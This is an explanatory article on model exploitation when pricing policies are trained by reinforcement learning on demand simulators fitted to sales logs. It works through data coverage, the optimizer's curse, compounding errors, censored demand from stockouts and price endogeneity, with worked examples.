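# Model exploitation when pricing policies are trained on a learned demand simulator

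## Background: learning prices from past sales through a demand simulator

A pricing policy is a rule that sets a price based on what a seller knows at the time. "Charge 10" is a policy, and so is "charge 10 while more than half the stock remains, then 8". People have long written such rules by hand, but a firm can also learn one from its own records. It fits a model of demand to past prices and sales, then has a computer search for the policy that earns the most under that model. The model serves as a demand simulator, taking the place of customers during the search. The search usually uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earned high rewards.

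The method is weakest at prices the firm rarely or never charged. The simulator's predictions there are guesses, some too low and some too high, and a search for high revenue tends to end at prices where the predictions are too high.

### Why today's price matters tomorrow

A firm usually cannot choose each day's price separately, because that price also affects later sales, most plainly by changing how much stock is left. A hotel that sells its last room cheaply on Monday has nothing left for the guest who would have paid double on Thursday.

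Customers also remember prices. In a field experiment on Tmall, Alibaba's retail site, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) changed each price at most once a day, partly because rapid changes can spoil a product's "price image" (*Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* that British insurers often make several targeted price changes within a week. Competitors may therefore respond to a price cut within days.

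Reinforcement learning represents such carry-over as a Markov decision process. The state is the seller's situation when choosing a price, the action is the price, and the reward is what the seller earns in that period. The transition is the probability distribution of the next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the current state, so if customers remember last week's discount, the state has to include it.

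Bian, Wang and Qi (2024), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, set out a compact version for a seller with a fixed stock and no new deliveries. The state is the number of units left, x. At price a customers want D units, and the seller cannot sell more than it has, so the reward is a × min(D, x) and the next state is x − min(D, x). The value of charging a in period t is then

Qₜ(x, a) = E[ a × min(D, x) + Vₜ₊₁(x − min(D, x)) ],

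where E denotes an average over random demand and Vₜ₊₁ is the most that the seller can expect to earn from the remaining stock in the remaining periods.

Suppose an airline has one seat left and two days to sell it. At a price of 100, the seat will certainly sell today. At 150, it will sell today with probability one half, and if it doesn't, a buyer will certainly pay 120 tomorrow. On today's revenue alone, 100 is the better price, since 150 brings in only 75 on average. But 150 is better over both days, because the chance of selling tomorrow adds 60 on average, for a total of 135. Since the value of a price today depends on expected revenue tomorrow, a wrong demand prediction for the last day also changes the estimated value of prices on earlier days.

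Real applications need richer states. On Tmall, Liu and colleagues described each product by its price, recent sales, customer traffic and competition. For some products they used revenue per visitor as the reward, because swings in traffic would otherwise obscure the effect of the price. If nothing carries over from one customer to the next, the problem reduces to choosing the best price for each customer separately, a one-step case called a contextual bandit.

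### From the log to the market

The work starts from logged data, a record of past situations, the prices charged in them and the sales that followed. The rule or habit that produced those prices is called the behaviour policy. It was rarely an experiment, and Bian and colleagues note that firms typically choose a limited set of prices for operational or business reasons, without exploring the whole range.

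Next the firm fits the simulator. *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* (2025) uses a typical method. For each product, it trains gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to predict the quantity sold from the price, recent demand, the season and the prices of related products. It adds random noise to each prediction so that the simulated sales vary as real ones do.

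Training then runs in a loop, often millions of times. The program picks a price in a simulated situation, the simulator returns sales and the next situation, and the program adjusts the policy. When training ends, the firm deploys the policy, using it to set prices for real customers.

Firms train pricing policies in a simulator because reinforcement learning learns from bad actions as well as good ones, and bad actions in a real shop lose money. Liu and colleagues warn that even a slightly wrong price can quickly cause a large loss online. Randomised experiments are a more careful way to try prices on customers, but they are also expensive. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, presents simulators calibrated to historical data as the cheaper alternative.

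The saving is real only if the simulator is good enough, and opinions on that have differed. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that pricing, unlike robotics and games, had no accurate simulator. They instead trained their policies first on past decisions by human pricing specialists.

### A simulator for insurance quotes

Treetanthiploet and colleagues built a simulator for price comparison websites that shows the whole procedure on a small scale. A customer enters details such as age and past claims, several insurers quote, and the customer accepts one offer or none. An insurer does not see its rivals' quotes at the time and receives only summaries of them later. Even a successful product may sell on fewer than 2% of its quotes. A program learning on live customers would therefore get very little feedback while quoting unstable and possibly ruinous prices.

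The core of the simulator is a conversion model, which predicts the probability that a customer accepts the insurer's quote, given the customer's details, the market's prices and the quote itself. The researchers constrained the model so that this probability never rises as the quote rises. One simulated sale works as follows.

1. The program draws a customer and the matching market prices from recent data.
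2. The policy sets a quote from the customer's details alone.
3. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the simulated customer accepts if the number is no greater than the predicted probability.
4. If the customer accepts, the reward is the expected first-year profit at that quote.

With so few acceptances, nearly every reward would be zero. The researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no outcome with the predicted probability of acceptance. A quote with a profit of 100 and a predicted 2% chance of acceptance then earns a reward of 2 every time, instead of 100 about once in fifty quotes. The policy learns considerably faster, but its reward now comes directly from the conversion model and includes that model's errors.

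The policy trained in this way earned more than five of the six alternatives, all but the one that had perfect knowledge of the market. A policy that quoted at random lost money very quickly. These results come from synthetic data. The researchers modeled 35,000 artificial customers on real quotes from the insurer Esure and specified the "true" acceptance curve themselves.

Two features of that artificial market made the simulator's task easier than it would be at a real firm. First, the past quotes varied at random around the average of the five top-ranked offers, with a standard deviation of 30%, so the log covered most of the prices the policy could choose. Second, the acceptance curve reached zero well within the observed price range. Beyond that range, the simulator held its last prediction constant. That prediction was already zero at the expensive end, and at the cheap end the true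 curve rises by little more than one percentage point further. The experiment supports the training method, but it provides little evidence about a firm that has tried only a few prices.

### Commercial use

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, finds that field applications are rare outside a few areas such as games and robotics, and that few are well documented. One of the recent cases closest to pricing comes from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that decides how large a bonus to pay a user for watching an advertisement. A larger bonus resembles a lower price. It attracts more users but costs the company more for each of them, and it may lead them to expect more next time.

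Their simulator predicts whether the user takes the offer, whether they watch to the end, what the advertiser pays and how the user's situation changes. The policy learns from a mixture of logged and simulated events. In live A/B tests, which randomly split users between two versions, this policy raised net profit per user by about 8% over a policy trained without the simulator. Later, going back to a method without the simulator cut profit by 6.6%.

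*Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes a pricing system at Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, that learns from past records how demand responds to price and then picks the next price. In a randomised test, the system increased sales value by 1.16% and the number of purchases by 1.70%. It looks one step ahead and does not use reinforcement learning, but it also depends on a response curve learned from logged data.

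### Support and sparse data

Whether a simulator can be trusted at a given price depends first on whether the log contains that price. The support of the logged data is the set of situation-price pairs (s, a) for which π_b(a | s) > 0, where π_b(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy, the old pricing rule, charged price a in situation s. A price can therefore be common in the log but unsupported in a particular situation. If a hotel charges 200 only on public holidays, its log may contain many sales at 200 but none at that price on an ordinary Tuesday.

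The log will never contain data on a price outside the support, however long it grows. Data on a price inside the support are sparse if that price is rarely quoted, but a longer log helps. When customers accept few quotes, even a price that is quoted often may have few sales to learn from. At a 2% acceptance rate, for example, 100 quotes at one price produce two sales on average, and none about one time in eight.

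The two-price example isolates the harder problem, missing support. A shop has only charged 8 and 10. It sold 60 units per period at 8 and 54 at 10, over so many periods that noise is negligible. It has ample stock and its customers do not remember past prices, so no period affects another and revenue is price times units sold. The new pricing system may charge up to 30.

Above 10, true demand falls by 9 units for each unit of price and reaches zero at 16. The firm does not know this.

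| Price | In the log? | True units sold | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 60 | 480 |
| 10 | yes | 54 | 540 |
| 12 | no | 36 | 432 |
| 14 | no | 18 | 252 |
| 16 to 30 | no | 0 | 0 |

For prices between 10 and 16, revenue is p × (144 − 9p), which falls as p rises. The best price is therefore 10, which the shop already charges some of the time. (The only price below 10 in the example is 8.) The firm would learn nothing about the prices in the rows below them from another ten years of sales at 8 and 10.

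### Model exploitation and ordinary forecast error

Every demand model makes errors. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) fitted demand models to an online retailer's fifty best-selling products and tested them on later periods. The models reached an R² of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Such errors can do little harm. Suppose the shop's simulator predicts sales of 57 units at price 10, when the true figure is 54. It overstates revenue by 30, but 10 still looks better than 8, so the shop still charges 10 and earns 540.

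Another simulator might correctly predict sales of 60 units at price 8 and 54 at price 10, but wrongly predict 50 at price 14. Simulated revenue at 14 is 700, so training moves the policy to that price, where actual revenue is only 252. This is model exploitation, a gain in simulated revenue that comes from the simulator's errors and is absent in the market. Compared with price 10, the policy gains 160 per period in the simulator, but the shop loses 288. The usual test on held-back data would not have caught the problem, because those sales also took place at 8 and 10. The harmful simulator would have scored perfectly on that test, ahead of the harmless one.

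A formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, rests on the same contrast. Write J(π) for the expected revenue of policy π. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_market(π) > J_market(π′) while J_simulator(π′) > J_simulator(π).

The definition depends on how the model ranks policies, not on the size of its errors, so a model with small prediction errors can still fail. Formally, the definition concerns errors in the transition, whereas the shop's error is in predicted sales and therefore in the reward. The researchers nevertheless expect the idea to apply wherever an imperfect model guides a search. The definition also describes only what could go wrong. A simulator may rank two bad policies in the wrong order without costing anyone money, as long as training ends at neither.

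One check compares the return the model predicts for a trained policy with the return the policy achieves. *Dream-MPC* (2026) runs this check on a simulated balancing task and finds only small differences. For a shop, the check has two drawbacks. It would show a gap for the simulator that predicted 57 units, even though that simulator did no damage, and the firm can measure the gap only by charging the price.

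Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) reported in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that learned policies often exploited regions where their model had little training data. *RENEW* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model is unreliable outside the support of its data and that a policy that plans with the model will find those regions.

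## Why training seeks out the simulator's errors

Training favours prices that the simulator overrates, for three reasons. Noise in the estimates can make a price look best by chance. Where the data has no coverage, predictions can be wrong in a way that more of the same data will not correct. And when today's sales determine tomorrow's situation, small errors accumulate from one period to the next.

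Engineers encountered the problem before it had a settled name. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces discussion of controllers exploiting their models to a 1996 control paper, and says the term "model exploitation" became established after two papers from 2018 and 2019. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from fixed logs, devotes a section to the problem.

### Selection among noisy estimates

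Suppose a shop is choosing among ten prices that all truly earn 540 per period, though it does not know this. It estimates the revenue at each price from past sales. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 20. No single estimate is biased. But the shop will choose the highest of the ten, and the highest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54 on average. The winning price therefore reports, on average,

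540 + 20 × 1.54 ≈ 571.

The shop expects 571 and earns 540. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero, and the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average.

The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. If every price's revenue estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the true revenue of the best price, and the price chosen cannot earn more than that. They relate the bias to overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its sample along with the pattern. If the firm uses the same simulator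 to forecast the policy's revenue, it gets the same inflated figure.

The overstatement grows slowly as more candidate prices are added. It is about 50 with 100 equally good prices and about 65 with 1,000. A pricing policy also makes a separate choice in each situation. If each situation has its own ten noisy estimates, the policy's simulated revenue in each is too high by about 31 on average. Averaging over situations does not reduce this bias, because it is upward in all of them.

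Real demand models usually overstate revenue by less than this, for two reasons. First, a fitted demand curve uses the same few parameters at every price, so its errors at different prices tend to be correlated. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, notes that an error which raises every candidate's score equally cannot change the winner. If every pair of the ten errors has a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement falls by half, to about 15. Second, true revenue differs from price to price. If it has a standard deviation of 20, as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead is real and the overstatement is about 22. Smith and Winkler also found that disappointment shrinks as the true values spread further apart. They corrected some of their published figures in 2007, but this pattern held.

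Unequal noise makes the problem worse, and logs of past prices nearly always have it. Suppose all ten prices still earn 540, but the shop has charged nine of them often, so their estimates each have a standard error of only 5, and has charged the tenth rarely, so its standard error is 50. If the noise were equal, each price would have the highest estimate 10% of the time. With unequal noise, the highest of the nine precise estimates averages about 547, so the rarely charged price typically needs an error of only about 7 to beat it. That is a small fraction of its standard error, so it has the highest estimate about 44% of the time. When it does, its estimate averages about 585.

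So far the shop has overestimated its revenue but lost none, since every price earns the same. If the price with sparse data truly earns 500 instead, it still has the highest estimate about 17% of the time, and the shop then loses 40 in every period. This loss is usually called regret, the revenue lost by following a policy instead of the best one. Had the shop estimated that price as precisely as the others, it would almost never have chosen it. Methods that mark down uncertain predictions are designed for this case.

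By contrast, the shop is likely to pass over a price it knows well. Arbuzov considers ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate, for an item that is worth the same to all of them. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about one time in 500. Similarly, if a shop knows the revenue from its current price exactly and compares it with uncertain estimates for nine equally good alternatives, it will nearly always switch, even though it gains nothing.

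More data reduces this kind of error. Four times as many periods at each price would halve the standard errors, and the overstatement would fall from 31 to about 15.

### Errors that more data do not reduce

In the two-price example, noise is negligible. Suppose the shop's simulator fits a straight line through average sales at the two known prices, 60 units at a price of 8 and 54 at 10. At a price of 14, the line predicts sales of 42 units, but true demand is 18.

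Statistical software will attach a standard error to that prediction, but it covers only the noise in the two averages. The prediction at 14 equals three times the average at 10 minus twice the average at 8, so if each average has a standard error of 1 unit, the prediction has one of about 3.6. A hundred times as much data would cut this to 0.36 but leave the prediction at 42, still 24 units too high.

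A wrong guess outside the support can also be too low, and it then usually does less harm. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a result that shows why. They study programs that choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Put in terms of revenue, let R be true revenue, R̂ simulated revenue, p\* the best price and p̂ the price with the highest simulated revenue. Then

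R(p\*) − R(p̂) ≤ [R(p\*) − R̂(p\*)] + [R̂(p̂) − R(p̂)].

The left side is the regret. The first bracket is how much the simulator underestimates revenue at the best price, and the second is how much it overestimates revenue at the chosen price. Errors at other prices do not affect the limit. With the straight line, the simulator predicts revenue at 10 correctly and overestimates revenue at 14 by 336 (588 against 252), and the regret of 288 is within that limit. If the line had been too steep, the simulator would have underestimated revenue at 14, and the shop would have stayed at 10 and lost nothing. An underestimate can cause a loss only at the best price, and that loss is a missed opportunity rather than model exploitation.

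*Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, 2026) shows the same kind of error on a larger scale. Iyer generated artificial stores in which known formulas determine the true effect of any price or promotion plan, and trained several kinds of model on the plans that merchants typically made. The records contained temporary cuts of 10% to 40% but no price change labelled as lasting. A neural simulator treated a lasting 10% cut as another temporary promotion and predicted 6.4 times the true gain in sales. In one type of store, using the simulator to choose the regular price lost 9.5% of revenue.

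Iyer then tried four changes to the training, each meant to help the simulator learn the effects of actions better. In that type of store, the error on plans outside the records was 1.06 before the changes and 1.05 to 1.06 after them. An error of 1.06 means being wrong by a factor of about 2.9. Iyer's explanation is that the changes altered how the simulator learned but didn't change the data in the history.

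### Errors that build up over time

The two-price shop starts afresh each period, but a hotel's earlier bookings reduce the number of rooms it has left to sell. Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms for a given date, and at the current price the simulator predicts five bookings a day when six come in. After ten days the simulated hotel has 50 rooms left and the real one has 40. From then on, the policy is trained for a situation that the real hotel is not in.

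Parikh and colleagues divide the error in a policy's simulated value into response error, which comes from predicting the wrong revenue in situations that really occur, and state-displacement error, which comes from averaging over the wrong situations.

The standard limit on the total is the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Revenue one period later counts γ times as much as revenue now, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that roughly 1/(1 − γ) periods matter. This number is the effective horizon. Let ε_R be the largest error in expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the transition, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and simulated probabilities of each next situation. Then, for every policy and every starting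 situation,

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the policy's true value and V̂ its simulated value. Reward errors grow in proportion to the horizon. Transition errors grow with its square, because a wrong situation today affects every later period.

A simulator with ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02 looks very good, since this ε_T means it puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next situations. At γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, and the lemma limits the error to 1. At γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100 and the limit is also 100, so the lemma rules out nothing.

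Part of that is slack in the old proof, which lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the probability every period until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr remove the slack and obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same simulator at γ = 0.99, the limit is about 50, still half of the maximum. Some pairs of processes have values that differ by exactly this amount, so no general limit can be lower. The regret can be up to twice as large, since the simulator may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate that of the chosen one.

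*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the improved bound to derive a safe horizon. If the simulator assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong outcomes, and its rewards are right, then no policy can beat another by more than ε in the simulator while losing to it by more than ε in the market, provided the effective horizon is below √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.01 and ε equal to one period's maximum revenue, that limit is ten periods (the exact formula gives eleven). The tolerance ε is necessary because, where policies can vary continuously, a simulator's transitions put at least one pair of policies in the wrong order unless they rank all policies exactly as the market does or give them all the same value.

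Firms can shorten the horizon, but *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may lead to short-sighted decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2019 compromise that starts many short simulated runs from situations in the log, so errors have little time to accumulate.

All of these limits use the largest error anywhere, which a firm with gaps in its log cannot know. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version with an average in its place. For known rewards,

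|J_market(π) − J_simulator(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × E[ ‖P − P\*‖₁ ],

where V_max is the largest possible value, P and P\* are the simulated and true transitions, and ‖P − P\*‖₁ adds up the differences in probability as before. The average E runs over the situations and prices that the new policy would produce in the real market. The log contains those that the old policy produced.

A simulator's average error can be much higher under a new policy than on the log. Suppose the old policy charged a certain price 1% of the time, and the simulator has a transition error of 0.1 at that price and none elsewhere. The average error is 0.001 on the log, but 0.1 for a new policy that always charges that price, a hundred times as much. Jiang's condition for carrying a low error over from the log limits the ratio of how often the new policy chooses any combination of situation and price to how often that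 combination appears in the log. The condition fails if the new policy chooses a price that the firm never charged. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a related bound with two terms, one for the simulator's error on the log and one for the new policy's distance from the old policy.

Jiang adds that the lemma requires simulated probabilities close to the true ones, but many simulators predict a single next situation and keep the squared error of that prediction small. If a hotel is equally likely to have no rooms or one room left tomorrow, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is half a room, which is impossible. Jiang suggests that this mismatch may explain much of learned simulators' reputation for compounding errors. Squared error is good enough where a policy's value changes smoothly with the situation. An error of half a room hardly matters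 when fifty remain, but it does when the hotel may be sold out.

### Low test error and high regret

Firms usually judge a simulator by its error on a held-back part of the log. The main theorem in a paper by You and colleagues limits the regret to twice the largest gap between simulated and true value among all the candidate prices. This holds because the chosen price has at least as much simulated revenue as the truly best price, and the simulated revenue of each can be wrong by at most the largest gap. The theorem requires that the search finds the candidate with the highest simulated revenue, but it assumes nothing about the shape of demand. A low test error does not guarantee a small limit on regret, because the test error is an average over the log, while the limit depends on the largest gap over every price the policy may choose.

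If the new policy chooses no price more than 100 times as often as it appears in the log, the simulator's mean squared error on the policy's prices is at most 100 times its mean squared error on the logged prices, so its root-mean-square error is at most ten times as large. If the policy ever chooses prices outside the log's support, the error on logged prices no longer limits the error under the policy.

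The two-price shop can lose all the revenue it could have earned even when its simulator has zero test error. If the simulator is right at prices of 8 and 10 but predicts sales of 20 units at 30, simulated revenue at 30 is 600, so training settles on that price. No customer buys at 30, and the regret is 540.

This is a statement about what can happen. You et al. conclude that the correlation between test error and success tends to zero, but this does not follow from the possibility alone. A simulator that is accurate on the log might usually be accurate elsewhere too, and only experiments can show whether it is.

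Even inside the support, a good average leaves room for substantial regret. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well data cover a target policy with a number C. For a policy that always charges one price, C is 1 divided by that price's share of the log. They prove that for any method of choosing, and for C of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret is at least

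¼ × √(C × mean squared error).

A price that makes up 1% of the log has C = 100. If the simulator's revenue predictions have a mean squared error of 100 over the log, a typical error of 10, the regret can reach at least 25 however carefully the firm chooses. Huang and colleagues describe the same failure in the learned reward models used with language models. When a program generates several answers to each school mathematics problem and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of answers grows.

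The experimental evidence so far is mixed. You et al. trained models for two simulated tasks, navigation and pushing an object. On the pushing task, three models had similar test errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, test error had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024), while a measure of accuracy in the situations the planner reached had a rank correlation of 0.62. These figures are rough because there were only three training runs per setting.

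Iyer's study is much closer to pricing. It compared 25 versions of three kinds of model, first on the merchants' own plans and then on plans outside the records, such as cuts of 50% and 60%. Across all 25, the models that forecast better on the merchants' own plans also tended to do better on the new ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.66. A firm can therefore sensibly use test error to choose between quite different kinds of model.

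Among the twelve versions of the neural simulator, the correlation depended on when merchants ran their promotions. When they chose weeks at random, it was still positive, at 0.64 and 0.43 in two types of store. When they chose weeks of strong demand, as real merchants tend to do, it was mostly negative, reaching −0.69 in one setting. The versions that forecast best had learned most from the merchants' plans, and those plans made promotions look more effective than they were. But in the type of store where the correlation reached −0.69, it was close to zero when promotions were tied even more closely to demand.

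Iyer also measured regret directly, as the revenue lost by using a model to choose among five changes to the regular price. Among the twelve versions of gradient-boosted trees, those that forecast better tended to lose more revenue in all eight settings, with correlations from −0.29 to −0.74. These results come from artificial stores because Iyer's real sales data could only be used to score plans that a merchant had actually run, even if rarely.

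## Checking which prices the logged data cover

A low test error guarantees little about prices outside the log, so a firm should check which prices the log covers before it trains a policy. Much of this work is counting prices, which the firm has to do separately for each kind of situation.

### Counting prices within each situation

Suppose an online shop has quoted 10,000 prices, half of them to new customers and half to returning ones.

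| Price | All quotes | New customers | Returning customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 500 |
| 25 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The shop has never quoted a price of 30 to a new customer, although that price looks well covered because it makes up 30% of the log. Suppose that 40% of returning customers bought at 30, and that 20% of new customers bought at 20. A decision tree that splits the data by price first will have only returning customers in its group for price 30. It cannot split that group by customer type, so it predicts that 40% of new customers would also buy at 30. Simulated revenue per new customer is then 12 at a price of 30 and 4 at a price of 20, so training moves all new customers to a price of 30.

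Counting by hand stops working when the situation has many features. Five features with four values each make 1,024 kinds of situation, so 10,000 quotes give an average of fewer than ten for each, even before they are divided by price. The usual substitute is a model that predicts the price from the situation, and its output estimates the behaviour policy's probabilities, π_b(a | s).

Such a model can hide the gaps it is meant to find. If the two-price shop charged 8 and 10 equally often, a normal distribution fitted to those prices has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is highest at 9, a price the shop never charged. A model restricted to the prices in the log avoids this mistake, but most such models still give every listed price a positive probability in every situation. The raw counts are therefore worth keeping next to the estimates.

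The next step is to flag every combination with a zero or tiny probability. A count of zero does not prove the price was impossible. If none of 5,000 new customers was quoted a price of 30, the shop can be 95% confident that the probability was below about 3 in 5,000. If there were only 30 customers, the limit would be about 10%, which rules out very little. The shop can often find out whether the price was possible, and so whether a longer log would help, by checking the written pricing rule or asking the people who set the prices. Where the probability is tiny, the shop should count sales as well as quotes.

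The description of the situation should also include whether the price was a promotion. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) studied a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over the 14 months before the experiment began, the median product in a store kept a single regular price, while temporary discounts changed what shoppers paid about every two weeks. A log like this contains several prices per product, but only one is a regular price, so a firm that ignores the promotion label will think it has tried several regular prices. Iyer's neural simulator made a similar error by treating a lasting price cut as another temporary promotion.

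### Full and partial coverage

The theory of learning from logs uses two standards of coverage, which Bian and colleagues compare for pricing. Full coverage means the log adequately represents every price the policy might consider, while partial coverage requires this only for the prices the best policy would choose.

The two-price shop does not have full coverage, because its new system may charge up to 30. It does have partial coverage, because the best price is 10 and the shop has often charged it. But the shop cannot know this, because the log would have been the same if demand had stayed at 54 units up to a price of 12. Charging 12 would then have earned 648, more than the 540 at a price of 10. Bian and colleagues describe partial coverage as untestable in advance and easily violated in pricing.

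After training a policy, a firm can test its coverage by listing the prices it chooses in each situation and counting how often the log contains those prices in that situation. If today's price affects tomorrow's situation, the firm should also run the policy in the simulator and check whether the log covers the situations it reaches. For example, a hotel that always discounted early may have no record of having half its rooms unsold the day before arrival, and so no data on any price in that situation.

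### Demand hidden by stockouts

Sales figures can be misleading even for a well-covered price, because a shop that runs out of stock records what it sold rather than what customers wanted to buy. Statisticians call demand recorded this way censored. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning and records 100 sales when customers wanted 200.

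The dataset tracks 863 perishable products hourly in 898 stores across 18 Chinese cities and marks the hours when a product was out of stock. Usually, fewer than 2% of products are out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but 26% are by 8 p.m. Stockouts were more common at deeper discounts, so the log tends to omit the most demand at the lowest prices. This makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

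A small amount of unrecorded demand can greatly change a fitted demand curve. Suppose the two-price shop had stocked only 56 units per period. It would have sold 56 at a price of 8, where customers wanted 60, and 54 at a price of 10 as before. The straight line through the true demand figures predicts 84 − 3p units at price p, and its simulated revenue is highest at a price of 14, where the shop would actually earn 252. The line through the censored figures predicts 64 − p units, and its simulated revenue rises up to 30, the highest price the system may charge. It predicts 34 sales and revenue of 1,020 at that price, but nobody buys at 30, so the shop would earn nothing.

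A firm can check for this by computing, for each price in each kind of situation, the share of periods in which stock ran out. This requires fine-grained stock records. Wang and colleagues estimate that a one-day stockout typically lowers a week's sales by only 10%, so weekly totals hide it. They also point out that three widely used public retail datasets (M5, Walmart and Favorita) do not mark stockouts.

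A firm with hourly stock records can estimate demand during stockouts from the hours when it had stock, then train the forecast on the completed series. In Wang and colleagues' data, this improved accuracy by 2.73% and cut the average underestimate of demand from 7.37% to almost zero. Nobody can observe true demand during a stockout, so they tested the reconstruction by hiding sales from hours when stock was available. Those tests are informative only if demand during real stockouts follows the same patterns as demand in the hidden hours.

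Some logs cannot be repaired this way. *Offline Pricing and Demand Learning with Censored Data* proves that a record of prices, stock levels and sales is not always enough to identify even a near-optimal price. If the two-price shop had stocked 50 units and sold out every time at both prices, the log would show sales of 50 at each price, whether customers at a price of 10 had wanted 54 units or 500. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) studies sellers who run out repeatedly, and splits their regret into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that the log cannot resolve. Its upper bound on the unresolvable part falls exponentially as the log includes longer runs of consecutive stockouts, but rises in proportion to the number of periods in the plan.

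### When prices follow demand

A log can pass all of these checks and still give a false picture of demand, because the people who set the prices had reasons for choosing them. For example, a manager may charge more on a day they expect to be busy. Economists call a price endogenous when it depends on factors that affect demand but are missing from the model.

Suppose half of the two-price shop's days are quiet and half are busy, and the manager charges 10 on 80% of busy days and 20% of quiet ones.

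| | Units sold at 8 | Units sold at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 40 | 34 |
| Busy days | 80 | 74 |
| True average over all days | 60 | 54 |
| Average in this log | 48 | 66 |

Raising the price from 8 to 10 reduces the shop's sales by six, whether or not the day is busy. But average sales in the log rise by 18, because most of the days at a price of 10 were busy. A straight line through these averages predicts 246 sales at a price of 30. Preventing the fitted curve from rising would flatten it at 57 sales for both prices, which still misses the true fall.

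If the shop has recorded which days were busy, comparing prices within each kind of day gives the right answer, but only because the manager made exceptions. If the manager had charged 10 on every busy day and 8 on every quiet day, there would be no busy days at 8 to compare with, and the problem would be missing coverage instead of endogeneity. Counting the days at each price, separately for busy and quiet days, would reveal this.

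Often nobody recorded what the manager knew, so economists look for price changes that had some other cause. *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (2026) gives the example of a box of Cheerios that usually costs $3.00. A store might raise the price to $3.10 because its own costs went up, or because it expects strong demand. In the second case, good sales at $3.10 make shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. The method predicts each price from the store's costs, then compares weeks that have the same promotions and the same gap between actual and predicted price, but different predicted prices. This comparison isolates the effect of price if the remaining price differences are unrelated to unrecorded demand.

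Endogeneity can also make customers look more sensitive to price than they are, for instance when a store saves its discounts for weeks when shoppers are keen to buy. Bray and colleagues provide the best evidence on the size of this effect. Over 35 weeks, 82 stores of the Midwestern chain charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products, mostly 2% to 20% above or below the previous price, while 34 other stores priced as usual. The average price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price, was −0.34 under random prices and −1.97 in the other stores. Before the experiment, the stores with random prices had averaged −2.05.

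At an elasticity of −1.97, a 10% price cut raises revenue by about 8%. At −0.34, it lowers revenue by about 7%. A policy trained on a simulator fitted to the chain's ordinary logs would have learned to discount products whose discounts lose money. Bray and colleagues tried to close the gap between the two estimates by controlling for promotions, allowing for slower responses, and using only the price changes that followed from wholesale prices or other outside causes. None of these corrections worked, which is a reason not to rely on the cost method in groceries.

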